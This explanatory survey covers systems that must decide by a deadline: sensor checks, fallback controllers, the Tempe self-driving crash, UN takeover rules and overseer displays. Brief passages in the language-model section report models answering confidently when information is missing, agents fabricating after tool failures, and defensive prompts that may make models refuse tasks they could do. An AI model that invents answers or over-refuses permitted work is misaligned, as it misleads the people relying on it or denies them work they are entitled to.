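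Later work has tried to relax this assumption. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) still needs it for its proof, but in simulations its methods met their target for all three classes. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) fills in each missing value several times and then reweights the calibration cases. It reports a guarantee for general kinds of missingness, with narrower intervals than earlier methods. But *Beyond Imputation* (2026) warns that a guarantee for every pattern of missing values can make the intervals too wide to be informative. If a system often decides without a particular channel, the safest approach is probably to collect past cases in which that channel was late and calibrate on those.

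### Checking sensors and choosing the next measurement

These methods assume that the system knows which readings are missing. To find faulty readings, it can predict each sensor's value from related sensors and compare the prediction with the reading. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera, 2013; online version of a paper from the late 1990s) turns this check into an anytime algorithm. A reading is an "apparent fault" if it is too improbable given the related readings. Because a faulty sensor also distorts the predictions for related sensors, the algorithm uses a second model to infer which sensors are really faulty from the pattern of apparent faults.

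In a small example with five gas-turbine sensors (m, t, p, g and a), g is faulty. Each sensor starts with a 0.5 probability of being faulty. Sensor t is checked first and appears faulty, which could be due to a fault in t, m, g or a. Sensor m then appears correct, which nearly rules out faults in m, t and p and leaves g and a at 0.66 each. When g appears faulty, its probability rises to 0.99 and sensor a's returns to 0.50. If the deadline comes after these three checks, the system has found the fault in g but can't tell whether sensor a is also faulty.

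The algorithm chooses the order of checks by entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a sensor with probability p of being faulty, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If a sensor has probability p of being faulty, the entropy of its status is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and 0.08 bits when p = 0.01. The system next runs the check expected to leave the lowest average entropy across the sensors. Since calculating this in real time would take too long, the designer works out the order in advance and stores it as a decision tree. For 21 sensors, the full tree could have about a million nodes, but assuming at most one fault reduces this to 462 or fewer.

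Ibargüengoytia and colleagues tested the algorithm on 21 temperature sensors at a Mexican power plant. When checks in random order had reached 60% of the maximum quality, checks in the entropy-based order had passed 80%. With one of the stricter tests for an apparent fault, the algorithm missed 0.4% of severe faults, where the reading was off by at least half, and 5.8% of mild ones, where it was off by a quarter. The corresponding false alarm rates were 2.9% and 6.5%.

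Comparing sensors does not help if they all fail together, for example because they share a power supply. A correct reading of an unprecedented event may also look like a fault. If the system discards such readings, its data are missing not at random, and it loses some of the readings that matter most.

Entropy is a reasonable guide for learning the state of every sensor, but the most informative measurement may not be the most useful one for choosing an action. In the machine example, the vibration reading would reduce uncertainty about the fault by 0.275 bits on average. An oil test that moved the chance of a fault to 0 with probability 0.4, or to 0.5 with probability 0.6, would reduce it slightly more, by 0.281 bits. But the oil test would not reduce the expected loss, because continuing would never be worse than stopping, whatever the result.

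The system should therefore request the measurement with the greatest expected reduction in loss, taking into account the chance that it arrives in time. If the vibration reading has a 50% chance of arriving in time, requesting it reduces the expected loss by about 0.07. If a temperature reading would reduce the loss by 0.10 and has a 90% chance of arriving in time, requesting it reduces the expected loss by 0.09, so the system should request the temperature reading if it can wait for only one.

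### Language models and missing premises

A language model can face the same problem when a question omits a necessary fact. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing-premise problem as a question that no longer has a single valid answer because a premise has been removed. They built four sets of unanswerable mathematics questions, including 582 school problems, each with a number removed. One asks how many metres James runs in a week, and gives the length of each sprint, 60 metres, but not the number of sprints. The table shows the average length of the responses to the school problems and how often the model pointed out the missing number instead of answering.

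| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, premise missing | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Reasoning models typically wrote two to four times more when a premise was missing, and most of them abstained less often than the non-reasoning models. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. A system using such a model would spend the most time on questions that cannot be answered without more information.

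Fan and colleagues found that the models often noticed early that information was missing but kept reasoning. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two open models. They recognised that information was missing in 45% and 53% of cases but abstained in only 19% and 21%. The researchers then trained the models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. Abstention rose to 89% and 72%, and responses to unanswerable questions became about 85% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 92% to 87% in one model and from 98% to 93% in the other.

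In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the reasoning trace. They trained models with a penalty proportional to (n − k)/n, where n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the first sentence that mentions the gap. If a trace first mentions the gap in sentence 25 and continues for 75 more, the penalty is 0.75 before weighting. The training shortened traces by 44% on average and made the models abstain more often when they should, but it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 percentage points. The models had no more than 8 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on larger ones.

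Newer commercial models do better on some tests. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*. But a model may abstain often without recognising when information is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions when the correct answer was available, and its abstention rate rose by only 11.1 percentage points when the answer was removed. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions with a correct answer. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two models showed clear evidence of abstaining more when the answer was absent.

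Instructions seem to affect abstention more than extra reasoning does. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that did not exist. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased correct abstention from 61.5% to 65.8%, which was within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models that control robots, a defensive prompt raised the average abstention rate from about 0.12 to 0.82 for GPT 5.4 Mini and from 0.19 to 0.92 for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview. A designer who uses such a prompt also needs to check how often it makes the model refuse tasks it could do.

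*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined the built-in prompts of nine production frameworks for AI agents, and none included instructions for what the model should do if a tool returned an error or an unusable result. The software around the model should also mark each gap, for example with "vibration: no reading", instead of leaving the line out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which such placeholders restored much of the performance that language models lost when text was missing.

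How often a model should abstain depends on the harm from a wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored older models on factual questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is one half when λ is 1. A model that always abstained would score 0, and with λ at 1 the paper scored GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku both below that. GPT-4o was right on 38.2% of the questions and wrong on 60.8%, for a score of −22.6. Claude 3 Haiku was right on only 5.1% but scored higher, at −14.5, because it abstained on about three-quarters of them.

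Abstaining is not the only alternative to guessing. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models with a reward that depended on how they responded to a missing premise:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Give an answer that depends on the missing fact, such as a formula | 0.6 |
| Abstain | 0.3 |
| Answer with a stated assumption | −0.3 |
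| Answer with an unstated, invented value | −1.0 |

The models learned to abstain early in training, while their use of questions and conditional answers increased more gradually. Training only on complete problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score for handling missing premises from 22.8 to 8.7, whereas the new method scored 51.7.

A hard deadline may change this ranking. Asking is useful only if the reply can arrive in time, while a system can prepare a conditional answer in advance. In the machine example, the system could decide early to stop if the vibration reading is high and continue if it is low, then apply this rule as soon as the reading arrives. It would still need a default action if no reading arrives.

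## Fallback actions and handing control to a person

A system is guaranteed to act by its deadline only if it has a fallback action that takes a short, predictable time. Engineers can prepare one by computing the essential part of an answer first, by storing actions in advance or by keeping a simpler controller in reserve. Some systems instead hand control to a person, who also needs time to respond.

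### Imprecise computation

Around 1990, the computer scientist Jane Liu and colleagues developed imprecise computation, a scheduling method that splits each task into a mandatory part and an optional part. The mandatory part produces a rough but usable result, and the optional part refines it. The system reserves enough time for all the mandatory parts to finish by their deadlines and uses any remaining time for refinement. At a task's deadline, it drops any unfinished refinement.

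Suppose a robot has 100 ms to track nearby people and plan its route. Tracking has a mandatory part that takes 30 ms and an optional part that takes 40 ms. For route planning, the mandatory part takes 20 ms and the optional part 30 ms. Both tasks in full need 120 ms. If the robot completed all of tracking before it started planning, it would finish tracking after 70 ms and have no route at the deadline. If it runs the mandatory parts first, it has usable results for both tasks after 50 ms and can use the remaining 50 ms to improve them.

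One way to divide the remaining time is to minimise the total loss from omitted refinement,

E = Σ wᵢ(oᵢ − sᵢ),

where oᵢ is the length of task i's optional part, sᵢ is the time it receives and wᵢ is the loss for each millisecond omitted. If w is 2 for tracking and 1 for route planning, the robot should spend 40 ms refining the tracking and 10 ms refining the route, for a loss of 20. Refining the route first would give a loss of 40. The rule is different for refinements that are worthless until they finish, because the system then has to choose which ones to complete.

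Anytime algorithms suit this method well, but a designer can also write a fast and a slow program for the same task. Zheng and Chen's question-answering system and the game-playing agents that pair a fast model with a slow one work in a similar way.

The guarantee depends on the longest time the mandatory parts can take, not the average. If the mandatory part of route planning usually takes 20 ms but occasionally 80 ms, the two mandatory parts together can take 110 ms, and the robot may miss its deadline. A language model on a busy shared server has no dependable upper limit on its response time, so a stored rule or a small local program is a safer choice for the mandatory part.

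### Storing actions for later

Quevedo and Gupta (2013), in *Sequence-based Anytime Control*, consider a controller that shares its processor with other programs and sometimes gets no computing time. In cycles when it has time, it measures the state of a machine and calculates an input, such as a motor force. If time remains, it predicts the machine's next state, calculates the input for that state, and repeats these steps until time runs out. It stores the extra inputs in a buffer and applies them in later cycles if it cannot compute new ones.

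For example, suppose x is a machine's distance from its target, u is the controller's input, and x becomes 1.5x + u after each cycle. The controller normally applies u = −x, which halves the distance. Starting from x = 8, it applies u = −8, which brings x to 4. It then gets no computing time for two cycles. The table compares three fallbacks with what the controller would do if it could still compute.

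| | x after one cycle | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs computed | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Zero input | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Last input held | 4 | −2 | −11 |
| Stored inputs | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Holding the last input is the worst choice here because an input that was right at x = 8 is far too strong at x = 4. The stored inputs match newly calculated ones exactly only because the prediction was perfect. If a gust of wind pushes the machine to 7 instead of 4 in the first cycle, the stored inputs take it to 6.5 and then 7.75. That is better than the 15.75 it would reach with no input, but newly calculated inputs would have brought it to 1.75.

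The controller also needs a rule for handling old stored inputs when it calculates new ones. In an example from Quevedo and Gupta, it calculates five inputs in the first cycle, none in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. If it clears the buffer in the third cycle, it has no input left for the fourth and applies zero. If it keeps the old inputs, it can use the fourth one from the first cycle, although that input was calculated without the latest measurement. Keeping the old inputs worked better in a simulation of an unstable process, but Quevedo and Gupta caution that such simulations do not show which version is better in general.

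They also give conditions under which the system is certain to settle, on average, if nothing disturbs it. Let p₀ be the chance that a cycle brings no computing time, α the most by which the distance can grow in a cycle without input, and ρ the factor by which it shrinks with a calculated input. If the controller applies zero whenever it cannot compute, it is enough that

p₀α + (1 − p₀)ρ < 1.

In the example, α is 1.5 and ρ is 0.5, so p₀ must be below 0.5. If p₀ is 0.6, the distance grows by 10% per cycle on average. But if the controller calculates four inputs each time it gets the processor, the condition for the buffered version is easily met, and the distance shrinks on average to about a third of its previous value between one successful calculation and the next.

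This calculation treats each cycle as independent, but a busy processor often stays busy. Quevedo, Ma and Gupta (2014), in *Anytime Control using Input Sequences with Markovian Processor Availability*, allow for clustered shortages. Let j be the number of cycles between successive moments when the buffer is empty. The system settles if the average of αρ^(j−1) is below 1. In the example, a gap of three cycles multiplies the distance by 0.375, but a gap of one multiplies it by 1.5. Once a long shortage has emptied the buffer, each further missed cycle is a gap of one, so ten missed cycles in a row do much more harm than ten scattered ones.

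### The simplex architecture

A stored plan may fail if the computation that produced it was wrong. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, protects against wrong answers as well as late ones. It combines a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple, verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, and let F(x, Δt) be the set of states that the system might reach within the next cycle, starting from state x, whatever the complex controller does. The complex controller may keep control for another cycle only if

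F(x, Δt) ⊆ R,

meaning that every reachable state is recoverable. The monitor therefore doesn't need to judge whether the complex controller's reasoning is correct, or even whether it will produce an answer.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the complex controller could accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car does the following before it stops:

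- It travels 2.0 metres before the next check, reaching 20.2 m/s.
- It travels 4.0 metres during the braking delay.
- It travels 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.8 metres while braking.

The monitor must therefore switch if the obstacle is less than 46.9 metres away. If it used only the car's present speed, it would allow 44 metres for the delay and braking. A car that was 44 metres away and then accelerated until the next check would hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

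This guarantee depends on the assumptions behind R. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 74 metres to stop. A monitor that still switched at 46.9 metres would let it hit the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s. The designer can assume a wet road at all times, but the simple controller will then intervene much more often when the road is dry. The monitor also needs data showing that the obstacle is there and in the car's path. Finally, it needs reserved computing time that the complex controller cannot use. The reactor-control network had no such reserve and missed its deadlines when other programs shared its processor core.

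### Choosing a fallback

No single action is a safe fallback everywhere. Stopping is usually safe for a factory robot, but dangerous for a ventilator or a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Continuing in the same direction is fine on an empty road, but loses a game of Snake if a wall is ahead. Rejecting a laboratory sample avoids accepting a bad one but may waste a good one. Holding the last control input can drive an unstable machine away from its target.

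The choice of fallback action depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a bank must release or hold a payment at a cut-off time, and its fraud check hasn't finished. The bank loses 2 units if it holds a genuine payment and 30 if it releases a fraudulent one. If p is the chance of fraud, the expected loss is 2(1 − p) from holding and 30p from releasing, so the bank should hold the payment if p is above 2/32, or about 6%.

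The bank should use the fraud rate among payments whose checks do not finish, which may be higher than the average for all payments, as with late sensor readings. If 2% of all payments but 10% of those with unfinished checks are fraudulent, holding one of the latter has an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 3.0 for releasing it, so the bank should hold it.

The better fallback also depends on whether an action can be reversed. If the bank can recall a fraudulent payment the next day, reducing the total loss from 30 to 5, the expected loss from releasing falls to 0.5, and releasing becomes the better fallback. A reversible action lets the system use an answer that arrives after the deadline. Doing nothing is not always reversible, however, as with the patient in the opening example, who would have kept getting worse while Protos computed.

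The fallback can also vary with the situation. While its normal controller is working, a car can keep updating where it would stop if that controller failed, so it does not have to search for a hard shoulder after the failure. Designers should also consider what happens if many fallbacks occur at once. Holding one payment for an hour may do little harm, but a server failure that holds every payment in a country is much more serious.

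### The crash in Tempe

A person can serve as a fallback only if there is enough time for the system to alert them, for them to understand the situation and respond, and for their action to take effect. If they might not respond, the system needs another fallback.

On March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself under the supervision of an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had detected. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

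| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
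| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system suppresses action |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions, but stopped using them whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, it treated the woman as a newly detected object, with no record of her movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

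The system therefore had data and computing time but kept discarding the information it had gathered. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the system's limits on braking. The system did not brake for her because it predicted she would stay out of the car's path.

When the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began a one-second "action suppression". Uber had added this delay to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, because the system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist. During that second, the system held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took control first. It did not alert the operator, who was the main safeguard in an emergency, until the second was over.

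After the delay, the system would brake hard only if maximum permitted braking could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would only sound a warning and slow down gradually, even though braking hard could still have reduced the impact speed. The system also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. With this cap, braking immediately instead of waiting would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30–35 mph. With the cap of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum braking force, the impact speed would have been about 20–25 mph. These rough estimates suggest that the delay was only part of the problem.

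The car also had a simpler fallback, Volvo's own emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In the simplex architecture, the monitor determines which controller has priority.

The operator looked back at the road about one second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. She began to steer only 0.18 seconds after the alert, so she was probably reacting to what she saw rather than to the alert.

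NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It finds that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and not doing enough to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. NTSB attributes all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cites the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

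It is reasonable to name distraction as the cause, because an attentive operator might well have seen the woman and braked without an alert. But automation complacency is a known risk when someone monitors a system that rarely requires intervention, and the design provided no protection if it occurred.

After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, made the system keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. Uber simulated the crash with the new software and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation tested these changes together with others, so it does not show how much each one would have helped. Uber also reported no increase in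 false alarms without the suppression, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

### How long a person needs

About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. At 45 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in three seconds and needs another 29 metres to stop under constant braking at 7 m/s². If she had again taken three seconds to respond, the alert would have needed to come about 4.4 seconds before impact, instead of 0.2, to prevent the collision.

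Three seconds is a single measurement of a person whose job was to watch the road, so it is weak evidence of how long other drivers need. Designers need the whole distribution of takeover times, not just the average, measured in people doing what they are likely to be doing when the alert comes. If drivers take three seconds on average but one in twenty takes more than ten, a system that allows five seconds will fail at least one time in twenty. The measurement should also run until the driver has regained safe control, since touching the steering wheel may be only the first step.

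### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a vehicle and control its speed at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The driver does not have to control the car while the system is active but must be able to take over.

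When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It keeps driving in the meantime. Within four seconds it must intensify the warning and, unless the car is stationary, include a vibration or similar physical signal. If the driver has not responded, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it stops the car. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it can begin immediately.

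During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². It must stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its current lane. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. This requirement makes sense because stopping in the lane may be dangerous.

For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the system must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

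Ten seconds is more than three times as long as the Uber operator took in the earlier handover. More importantly, the regulation does not depend on the driver responding within that time. If the driver is slow, the car may stop unnecessarily, whereas the system in Tempe relied on the operator to prevent the collision.

The system also cannot leave an imminent collision to the driver. If avoiding one would require braking at 5 m/s² or more, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, using full braking force if necessary. It may not end the manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver has deactivated the system. For example, if a load falls from a truck 150 metres ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach it in about four seconds, so the driver may not have time to take over. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car in 130 metres, so it would have to begin almost at once to avoid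 the load.

The regulation requires the system to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, conscious movement or use of the controls. If the system cannot confirm availability within 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. If a driver lost consciousness at 130 km/h, the system could take 30 seconds to detect this, 15 for the warning, 10 for the demand and 9 to stop. The car could travel more than 2 km in that time, which is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself.

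A driver may count as available without paying attention, because someone reading a phone still blinks and moves. The regulation partly deals with this by requiring the car to suspend entertainment on its own screens when it issues a transition demand, but the driver can still look at a phone. For some ways of handing back control, the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road.

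This version of the regulation took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists later supplements up to December 2025, and their summaries mention no change to the transition times. In September 2026, a UN working party backed further changes, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes as concerning approval and compliance procedures. The United Nations also circulated a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems on July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months.

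## Telling human overseers what is missing

To correct a system's decision, an overseer needs some idea of what the system left out. Displaying everything rarely works, because people read slowly and reading uses up the time left before the deadline, so the designer has to choose what to show.

### Displays at NASA's mission control

Flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston faced this problem with the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013), the online version of a 1995 paper, describes how they worked from crowded screens of pressures, temperatures and voltages. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, they had to choose whether to let it continue, shut it down or send its fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too early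 could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

The second version of a program called Vista went into service there in 1993. It used a probabilistic model of the engines that included faults in both the sensors and the engines. Experienced engineers can often recognise a broken sensor from its output, for example when the readings rise and fall in a regular wave, or when a quantity that can only decrease appears to increase. The model included such patterns, so Vista could attribute a strange pressure reading to a faulty gauge instead of a leak. Once the probability of a fault passed a low threshold, Vista listed the possible faults by likelihood and the possible actions by expected utility.

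Vista also changed how much detail it displayed. Each subsystem had a panel that could grow from a short summary to a full set of readings, depending on the phase of the mission and the likely faults. The panels kept their relative positions so engineers knew where to look, and engineers could call up any other data themselves. Vista could rank faults by the expected cost of delay. Horvitz and Seiver say Vista's developers first created this measure for that purpose. The developers also experimented with displaying how quickly the value of the best available action was falling, which indicates how urgent the decision is.

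Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but they give no measurements of whether it improved decisions.

### The value of revealing information

In theory, free information never makes a perfectly rational decision-maker's choices worse on average, but people can process only a limited amount. Horvitz and Barry cite a classic finding that people can consider only five to nine items at once, and another study that found a limit of two in distracting surroundings. They therefore proposed a way to calculate whether an item is worth an operator's time.

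The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) compares the operator's best action with and without the extra item. Let E be the evidence on display and e the item that the computer could add. Let a(E) be the best action for someone who has only the evidence E. Then

EVRI = EU[a(E + e)] − EU[a(E)],

where the computer calculates both expected utilities from all the evidence it holds, including anything that remains hidden.

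Suppose the chance of a fault is 0.3 given the evidence on display and 0.7 given all the evidence. As in the earlier machine example, either error loses 1 unit. An operator who sees only the display will keep the machine running, with an expected loss of 0.7 given all the evidence. If the computer also shows the rest of the evidence, the operator will stop the machine, with an expected loss of 0.3. Showing the rest is therefore worth 0.4 units. If the chance given all the evidence were 0.1 instead, showing the rest would be worth nothing, because the operator would keep the machine running anyway.

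The net version of the measure (NEVRI) subtracts the expected loss from the delay while the operator reads. If each second of delay adds 0.05 to the expected loss, and the extra evidence takes 3 seconds to read, the net value is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. At that rate, the computer should reveal the evidence if it takes less than 8 seconds to read. In a faster emergency, where each second adds 0.2, the limit is 2 seconds.

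Finding the best set of items to display can take a long time, since 20 readings have over a million possible combinations. Horvitz and Barry suggest evaluating readings one at a time or in fixed groups. But the value of a reading can depend on what else is on display. For example, two readings might each raise the estimated chance of a fault from 0.3 to 0.45, and together raise it to 0.7. The pair is then worth 0.4, although each reading is worth nothing by itself. A correct reading can also do harm. Suppose the chance of a fault is 0.6 based on the displayed readings and 0.7 based on all the evidence. Adding a single reassuring reading that lowers the displayed figure to 0.4 would lead the operator to keep the machine running, so that reading has an EVRI of −0.4.

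These calculations assume that the operator always chooses the best action for the evidence on display. Another measure, the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), uses the probability of each action the operator might take. In the first example, stopping is 0.4 better than continuing. If revealing the evidence raises the chance that a trainee stops the machine from 20% to 60%, the EVDI is (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.16. To estimate such probabilities, expert trainers simplified the full engine model by removing the connections that trainees would not know about. Horvitz and Barry considered EVDI promising for training but preferred EVRI for live missions, where only experts made the decisions.

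Both measures treat the computer's full model as the standard of correctness. If the model were always right, the simplest display would be an instruction to stop the machine. One reason to involve a person is that they may know something the model leaves out, and neither measure accounts for this. Horvitz and Barry recognised the problem and were working on methods that would allow for gaps in the model.

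### What a flag should contain

EVRI also assumes that the computer already has the information it might reveal, which is not true of a missing reading. In the earlier example, having the missing vibration reading would reduce the expected loss by 0.13.

A flag about the gap is useful only if the overseer can do something about it, such as sending someone to read the gauge. If r is the chance that the overseer obtains the reading in time, g is the expected gain from having it, and c is the loss from the interruption, the flag is worth

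r × g − c.

With r = 0.6, g = 0.13 and c = 0.02, the flag is worth about 0.06, so the system should raise it. If the overseer cannot get the reading and knows nothing the system doesn't, r is zero and the flag only takes up their time.

A good flag answers five questions:

- What is missing, and why?
- Could it reverse the decision?
- When might it arrive?
- What will happen if the overseer does nothing?
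- When does the chance to intervene end?

A poor flag for the vibration reading would be:

> Warning: some data unavailable. Confidence: 70%.

The overseer cannot tell from this which reading is missing, whether it matters, or whether the 70% already allows for the gap. A better flag would be:

> No vibration reading has arrived since 14:02:10 because of a network delay. The chance of a fault is 30%. A high reading (1 chance in 3) would raise it to 70%, and you should then stop the machine. Half of delayed readings arrive within 30 seconds. The machine will keep running unless you stop it by 14:03:00.

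At 240 words per minute, this takes about 13 seconds to read. That is too long if only 20 seconds remain and the overseer also has to find the gauge. A shorter version takes about 3 seconds:

> Vibration reading late. If high, STOP. Otherwise keeps running. 20 seconds left.

The probabilities in a flag should come from past cases in which the reading was late. In the version of the example where high readings are late more often, the chance of a fault is 58%, so the flag above would give the wrong probability and the wrong default.

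Timing can matter as much as wording. The alert in the Tempe crash came too late to be useful, whatever its wording. If the overseer can't respond before the deadline, the system should take its fallback action and report what was missing afterwards, in case someone can still reverse the action.

### Why one confidence score is not enough

The same score can come from situations that call for different responses. Suppose a system reports a 40% chance that a machine has a fault. If a missed fault and an unnecessary shutdown would cause equal losses, the system should keep the machine running. The table shows three situations that could produce this figure.

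| Situation | Chance of a fault once resolved | Gain from waiting | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation unfinished, but will finish in time | 10% or 70%, equally likely | 0.20 | Let it finish |
| Reading late, with a 50% chance of arriving in time | 10% or 70%, equally likely | 0.10 | Wait or fetch the reading |
| Computation finished, no readings outstanding | 40% | 0 | Decide now |

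Acting immediately has an expected loss of 0.4 in all three cases. In the first, the overseer will learn whether the chance is 10% or 70%. If it is 10%, the loss is 0.1. If it is 70%, the overseer stops the machine and the loss is 0.3. The average is 0.2, so waiting reduces the expected loss by 0.2, before counting any loss from the delay. In the second case, the same gain is available only half the time. In the third, waiting gains nothing, although an inspection might still help.

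An overseer who sees only "60% confident that there is no fault" may give the computer more time when it needs a sensor reading, or send someone to check a sensor when the computer needs five more seconds. Unfinished computation and missing data can also occur together, so the display should show the state of each separately. For unfinished computation, it could show the current bounds and the expected finishing time, such as "between 10% and 70%, result in 8 seconds". A language model's stated confidence may also be less reliable when the system has cut off the model's reasoning.

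### AI advice under time pressure

Experiments with time limits suggest that people check advice less carefully when they are in a hurry. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens, working from a list of symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants received no advice, advice with the question, advice after making an initial choice, or a random mixture of the three.

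In the second experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes. About half of them saw a timer for the whole session and another for each puzzle, with a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle. The last column of the table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior. An inferior medicine earned half a point towards accuracy.

| Advice | Timer | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Same answer as faulty advice |
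|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| With the question | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| With the question | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After an initial choice | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After an initial choice | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Participants who saw the advice with the question agreed with faulty advice much more often under time pressure. Even then, they were far more accurate than participants without advice, so these results don't support withholding it from people in a hurry. Asking for an initial choice before showing the advice reduced agreement with faulty advice under time pressure from 59% to 44%, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle and did not significantly improve accuracy.

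In the first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute periods with and without a timer. They agreed with faulty advice 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, which was not a significant increase. Participants who had worked with a timer continued to work quickly after it disappeared, which may have hidden the timer's effect. This also suggests that overseers who are used to emergencies may rush decisions even when they have plenty of time.

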